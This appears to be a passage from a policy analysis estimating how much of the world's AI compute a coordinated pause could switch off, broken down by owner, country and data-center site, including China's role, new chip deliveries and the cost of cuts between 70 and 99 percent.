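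Inspecting data centers abroad requires the host country's consent, and hosts have a lot to lose. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that data centers and cloud computing accounted for 35.2 percent (RM123.5 billion) of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never materialize because of the American rules.

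So far, Malaysia has mostly cooperated. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the day before the November rule took effect that data center operators should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The United States has considerable leverage there as Malaysia's largest foreign investor, at about RM60 billion, compared with about RM38 billion each for China and Singapore. BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

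This is only modest evidence that Malaysia would accept a pause. Shutting out seven blacklisted companies protects the rest of its data center industry, but a 90 percent cut would stop most of it. Some of Malaysia's data centers also run social media and e-commerce services that people use every day.

Owners can also restructure to escape an order based on nationality. American officials tried to address this problem for blacklisted companies with a September 2025 rule that extended the restrictions to any company in which blacklisted firms own at least half. An owner could still avoid the rule by selling enough shares to fall to 49 percent. The government then suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce with China (Federal Register, 2025). A pause that relied on such a rule could be suspended in a similar deal.

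American hyperscalers could do something similar by moving their chips abroad into joint ventures with foreign majority owners. If they moved half of those chips, the United States would lose direct authority over about 5 percent of the world's compute. The ventures would probably still need American staff and software, so the practical loss might be smaller. The United States would keep its authority over chips inside its borders, regardless of who owned them.

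In November, President Donald Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad, according to Reuters' *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026). If companies responded by putting more of their new chips in the United States, fewer new chips would depend on a host country's consent.

By contrast, the November export rule now requires a license for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, but it exempts companies with American parents if exporters file reports. This makes it easier for Amazon or Microsoft to install chips in Johor than for a local cloud company. The United States would gain authority over more of the chips in Southeast Asia through their owners, though Malaysia would still control the electricity supply to those in Johor.

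## Adding up to 90 percent

Seven American companies own about 77 percent of the world's AI compute, so cutting the total by 90 percent would require at least 13 more percentage points from other owners. Adding up the estimates shows which other owners and governments would have to be included.

### The list by owner

At the end of 2025, the world had about 20.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e), counting chips from China's smaller designers. A 90 percent cut would have meant switching off 18.2 million. By the end of September 2026, the total had grown to about 39 million, and the same cut would have meant switching off 35.1 million.

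| Owner | End of 2025 | Share | September 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.2 million H100e | 70.3% | 26.7 million | 68.5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4.2% | 1.76 million | 4.5% |
| SpaceX | 0.55 million | 2.7% | 1.75 million | 4.5% |
| China, official purchases and Chinese-made chips | 1.36 million | 6.7% | 2.11 million | 5.4% |
| China, smuggled chips | 0.66 million | 3.3% | 0.84 million | 2.2% |
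| Tesla | 0.12 million | 0.6% | 0.12 million | 0.3% |
| Total | 17.74 million | 87.8% | 33.28 million | 85.3% |

The September figures are rough because they rely on projected sales, and Tesla's is simply its 2025 figure carried forward.

The owners in the table were 2.2 points short of 90 percent at the end of 2025. The 15 largest American and European neoclouds after CoreWeave could have closed the gap, since they had up to 0.85 million H100e:

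17.74 + 0.85 = 18.59 million H100e, or 92.0 percent

By September, the same list no longer quite worked. The upper limit for those 15 neoclouds had risen to 1.8 million H100e, but the total had risen too:

33.28 + 1.8 = 35.08 million H100e, or 89.9 percent

That shortfall is much smaller than the uncertainty about China. If China has 10 percent of the world's compute, as customs records suggest, the list reaches 92 percent. The list would also exceed 90 percent if Beijing kept the 600,000 H200s that Crawford describes in storage in Hong Kong switched off. Far fewer H200s have reached users on the mainland, where several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

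The list therefore consists of 23 companies and the Chinese government, which would have to pass the order on to Chinese owners. The Chinese government may find smuggled chips more easily than American investigators would because, as Epoch AI points out, selling them is not illegal in China. But it has discouraged companies from using Nvidia chips inside the country, so some owners may keep quiet about them.

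Orders to the five AI developers that Epoch AI tracks would have covered only about 30 percent of the stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks the top developers may capture a much larger share within a few years, which would make orders to them more effective.

### Removing one owner at a time

The next table uses end-of-2025 figures and leaves out one owner at a time. The middle column shows the largest cut the other owners on the list could make, with the 15 neoclouds at their upper limit. The last column shows the largest cut if everyone else in the world took part.

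| Left out | Rest of the list | Everyone else in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 92.0% | 100% |
| Tesla | 91.4% | 99.4% |
| SpaceX | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Smuggled chips in China | 88.8% | 96.7% |
| CoreWeave | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Oracle | 87.1% | 95.0% |
| All compute in China | 82.0% | 90.0% |
| Meta | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| Amazon | 79.7% | 87.6% |
| Microsoft | 74.7% | 82.7% |
| Google | 67.3% | 75.2% |

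Governments could leave out only Tesla without finding a replacement. They could replace SpaceX or the smuggled chips with smaller neoclouds, which had up to about 0.3 million H100e, or 1.5 percent of the stock. Without the smuggled chips, the total would be 88.8 percent. Adding the smaller neoclouds would raise it to 90.3 percent, but only if both groups of neoclouds are as large as they could be.

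In practice, a 90 percent cut requires China's participation. Without China, it would have needed every other AI chip in the world, including those in hospitals, universities and armies. The rest of the world could have cut 91.8 percent if smugglers had brought only 0.29 million H100e into China, but only 85.3 percent if they had brought in 1.6 million.

China's share was probably larger a few years ago. Chinese companies had about 244,000 H100e at the beginning of 2024, according to New York Times figures quoted in *Weekly*. That was as much as 15 percent of the 1.6 million sold worldwide by then, even without counting smuggled chips. Their official holdings had grown to 1.16 million by the end of 2025, but American companies' holdings had grown much faster.

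### The list by country

If the United States and China could reach only the chips inside their borders, getting to 90 percent would take another 8 percentage points, probably from five or six other countries.

Orders to American companies that own chips abroad would raise American reach to about 82 percent:

82 + 10 (China) = 92 percent

Washington and Beijing could then make a 90 percent cut without a formal agreement with any other government. But about 10 of the 92 points are American-owned chips in other countries, and countries hosting at least four-fifths of that compute would have to let American companies comply, even if nobody asked for exemptions. The total also depends on the guess that foreign-owned hardware in the United States makes up 2 percent of the world's compute. If the true figure is zero, the two governments reach exactly 90 percent, and if it is 4 percent, they reach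 94.

The lists by owner and by country include different chips. Microsoft's data centers in Dublin are on the owner list but outside American territory, while Core42's buildings in New York State are on American territory but not on the owner list. Deutsche Telekom's chips in Munich are on neither list unless Germany joins.

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found similar differences across the whole AI supply chain. They link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the chain, but activity on Swiss territory to only one. For Vietnam, they link headquartered companies to one position and activity on its territory to four. They stress that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough to give a government control, which also applies to data centers.

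### The list by site

Shutting down all 99 sites in Epoch AI's catalogue would cut the compute running worldwide by about 46 percent. Shutdown orders alone could achieve a 90 percent cut only if the catalogue covered nearly twice as much compute.

For the missing compute, the table uses the earlier guess at a mixture of 50-, 10- and 1-megawatt sites:

| Sites switched off | Number of sites | Cumulative cut |
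|---|---|---|
| Five largest | 5 | 13.5% |
| All catalogued sites | 99 | 46% |
| Plus missing sites of 50 MW | 319 | 78% |
| Plus missing sites of 10 MW | 869 | 95% |
| Plus missing sites of 1 MW | 2,709 | 100% |

Reaching 90 percent would require all the sites of 50 megawatts and about 390 of those with 10 megawatts, roughly 710 in total. About 610 of these are not in the catalogue. The owner list has only 24 entries, but it leaves out some chips that site orders would cover, such as Core42's.

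### How far the estimates could be off

The low, middle and high cases below are for the end of 2025. In the low case, the hyperscalers own 13.6 million H100e, the sum of their shares of each designer's chips. For CoreWeave and smuggling, the low and high values are the ends of Epoch AI's ranges. The low and middle values for the 15 neoclouds are guesses.

| Compute in millions of H100e | Low | Middle | High |
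|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 13.6 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| CoreWeave | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| SpaceX | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| China, official purchases and Chinese-made chips | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| China, smuggled chips | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| Tesla | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Next 15 neoclouds | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| Total | 17.13 | 18.34 | 19.55 |
| Share of 20.2 million | 84.8% | 90.8% | 96.8% |

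The high case keeps the hyperscalers at their middle value because raising everything at once would soon exceed the world total. The official Chinese figure is the same in all three cases. Epoch AI publishes ranges for Huawei's chips but warns readers in the data for *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, "Don't take them too literally."

Changing one estimate at a time shows which matters most:

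- **Smuggled chips:** from 1.8 points below the middle case to 4.7 points above it.
- **Hyperscalers:** 3 points in either direction, if they could own as much as 14.8 million H100e.
- **Next 15 neoclouds:** about 1 point in either direction.
- **CoreWeave:** 0.2 points at most.

An error in the smuggling estimate therefore has the widest effect. A high estimate makes 90 percent easier to reach if China takes part, because it moves chips from unknown owners to a country on the list, but harder to reach if China stays out. China's decision changes the total by about 10 percentage points, more than any of these errors.

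An error in the world total can leave owners' shares of it nearly unchanged. Epoch AI notes that its estimates for different owners can be wrong in the same direction, because they all depend on the same count of Nvidia chips. If that count is 10 percent too high, the estimates for most owners and for the world total are also too high, so the shares barely change.

Chips that nobody has counted are a bigger problem. If they were a full 10 percent of the world's compute, the most that Epoch AI considers likely, they would add 2.24 million H100e. Suppose Meta and Microsoft owned half of that and companies outside the list owned the rest:

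(18.34 + 1.12) ÷ (20.2 + 2.24) = 86.7 percent

This would lower the middle case by 4 points, more than any other error could, and leave it short of 90 percent.

### When owners keep some chips running

In the middle case, the list reaches 90.8 percent of the world's compute. Its members would have to idle nearly everything they own:

0.90 ÷ 0.908 = 99.1 percent

If they idled 95 percent instead, the cut would be 86.3 percent. An exemption for one company could also bring the cut below 90 percent. If Google kept 5 percent of its chips running for its search engine, that would be 1.2 percent of the world's compute, and the cut would fall to 89.6 percent.

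Compliance will probably vary. Suppose the 23 companies idle 98 percent of their chips, while the Chinese government manages 90 percent because it can't find all the smuggled ones:

16.32 × 0.98 + 2.02 × 0.90 = 17.8 million H100e, or 88 percent

A list can allow for this only by including more owners than perfect compliance would require. If every listed owner idles 95 percent of its compute, the list has to cover 94.7 percent of the world's compute to achieve a 90 percent cut. That is about 0.8 million H100e more than in the middle case, or all of the 0.3 million that smaller neoclouds might have plus about half of the roughly one million in other clouds and company server rooms. Adding those companies could take longer than drawing up the rest of the list.

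### How quickly the list goes out of date

A list of particular chips or buildings loses half of its coverage every time the world's stock doubles. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which means that it doubled in just under nine months. A list that covers 90.8 percent of the stock today would cover:

- 72 percent after three months
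- 56 percent after six months
- 35 percent after a year

A list of owners goes out of date more slowly because the same companies buy many of the new chips. The share held by the 23 companies and China fell only from 92.0 to 89.9 percent in the first nine months of 2026, using upper limits for the neoclouds. The largest new gap may be Anthropic's first gigawatt of TPUs, about 1.4 million H100e, because their legal owner is unclear. Adding that owner once the chips have arrived could raise the list's coverage by 2 or 3 percentage points.

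New deliveries matter even more once a pause has begun. Suppose that governments had cut the world's compute from 39 million to 3.9 million H100e at the end of September 2026, but that vendors kept delivering chips at the projected rate and buyers could switch them on:

| Time since the cut | New chips | Compute running | Remaining cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 3.9 million H100e | 90% |
| 3 months | 9.9 million H100e | 13.8 million | 65% |
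| 6 months | 22.4 million | 26.3 million | 33% |
| 9 months | 38.1 million | 42.0 million | none |

This is an extreme case, because companies under a shutdown order would presumably stop buying chips they couldn't use. But the cut would shrink even if only owners outside the pause kept buying. If they received 10 percent of a year's projected deliveries, they would add 5.8 million H100e and the cut would fall to 75 percent. Vendors might also offer them the chips that other customers no longer wanted.

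Stopping deliveries takes far fewer orders than switching off installed chips. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025:

| Designer | Shipments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 H100e | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 H100e | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 H100e | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 H100e | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 H100e | 2.9% |

The first four accounted for 97 percent of the shipments. All four are American, as is Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs. The United States could therefore stop nearly all new deliveries by issuing about five orders. The table omits smaller Chinese designers, but they sell too few chips to make much difference.

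Vendors' order books would also show who is about to become a large owner. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports, for example, that Anthropic's order of roughly 600,000 TPUs for 2026 equals three-quarters of the 800,000 that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter. A government that saw this order could add the buyer to its list before the chips arrived.

For chips that pass through server manufacturers, the vendor's records are less complete. About 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue comes from customers with headquarters in Taiwan, many of them presumably manufacturers, Epoch AI reports. Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of its data center revenue from these customers is for hardware that ends up with American and European buyers. If the same proportion applies to all of their purchases:

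0.20 × (1 − 0.76) = 4.8 percent of Nvidia's revenue

Nearly 5 percent of Nvidia's sales would then go through Taiwan-based companies to buyers elsewhere. That is nearly half of the 10 percent that a 90 percent cut can miss, so governments would also need delivery addresses from the server manufacturers.

### Cuts of 70, 80 and 99 percent

A smaller cut would be much easier to organize. The table uses the September 2026 stock of compute. The numbers of sites again depend on the guessed mix of site sizes. The last column shows when total sales since 2022 equaled the compute that would be left running.

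| Cut | Left running | Owners | Countries, by location | Sites | When the world had this much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 11.7 million H100e | five hyperscalers and CoreWeave | 1 | about 260 | mid-2025 |
| 80% | 7.8 million | also SpaceX, Tesla and the next 15 neoclouds | 2 | about 370 | early 2025 |
| 90% | 3.9 million | also Chinese owners and perhaps some smaller companies | 7 or 8 | about 710 | summer 2024 |
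| 99% | 0.39 million | nearly everyone | 21 to 26 | about 2,400 | spring 2023 |

The United States could make a 70 percent cut by itself, since 72 percent of the compute is on its territory. If it also gave orders to American companies abroad, it could come close to an 80 percent cut or slightly exceed it, without China. Either cut would leave almost no room for exemptions.

Raising the cut from 80 to 90 percent halves the compute left running, but it requires China's participation. At the current growth rate, compute doubles about every nine months, so governments that couldn't persuade China might get a similar result by making an 80 percent cut about nine months earlier.

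The financial cost rises more evenly. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion to build, including the chips. With about 34 gigawatts running worldwide, every additional 10 percentage points would idle hardware and buildings worth:

3.4 gigawatts × $38 billion = about $130 billion

Going from 90 to 99 percent would idle slightly less capital than going from 80 to 90, but involve more than three times as many sites and about three times as many governments. At 99 percent, only 390,000 H100e could stay on. Smuggled chips in China alone probably exceed that, so even a full shutdown everywhere else would fall short of 99 percent if Beijing couldn't find most of them.

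Buterin's hope of leaving small countries out is roughly realistic for a 90 percent cut, because the United States and China could make most of that cut themselves. A 99 percent cut leaves only 1 percent of compute for refusals and exemptions, and one medium-sized country with a single large campus could use all of it.

MIRI's draft treaty would cover even more of the world's compute. Its limit of 16 H100e per cluster might leave about 0.4 percent outside monitored facilities, but only if every country with larger clusters signed.
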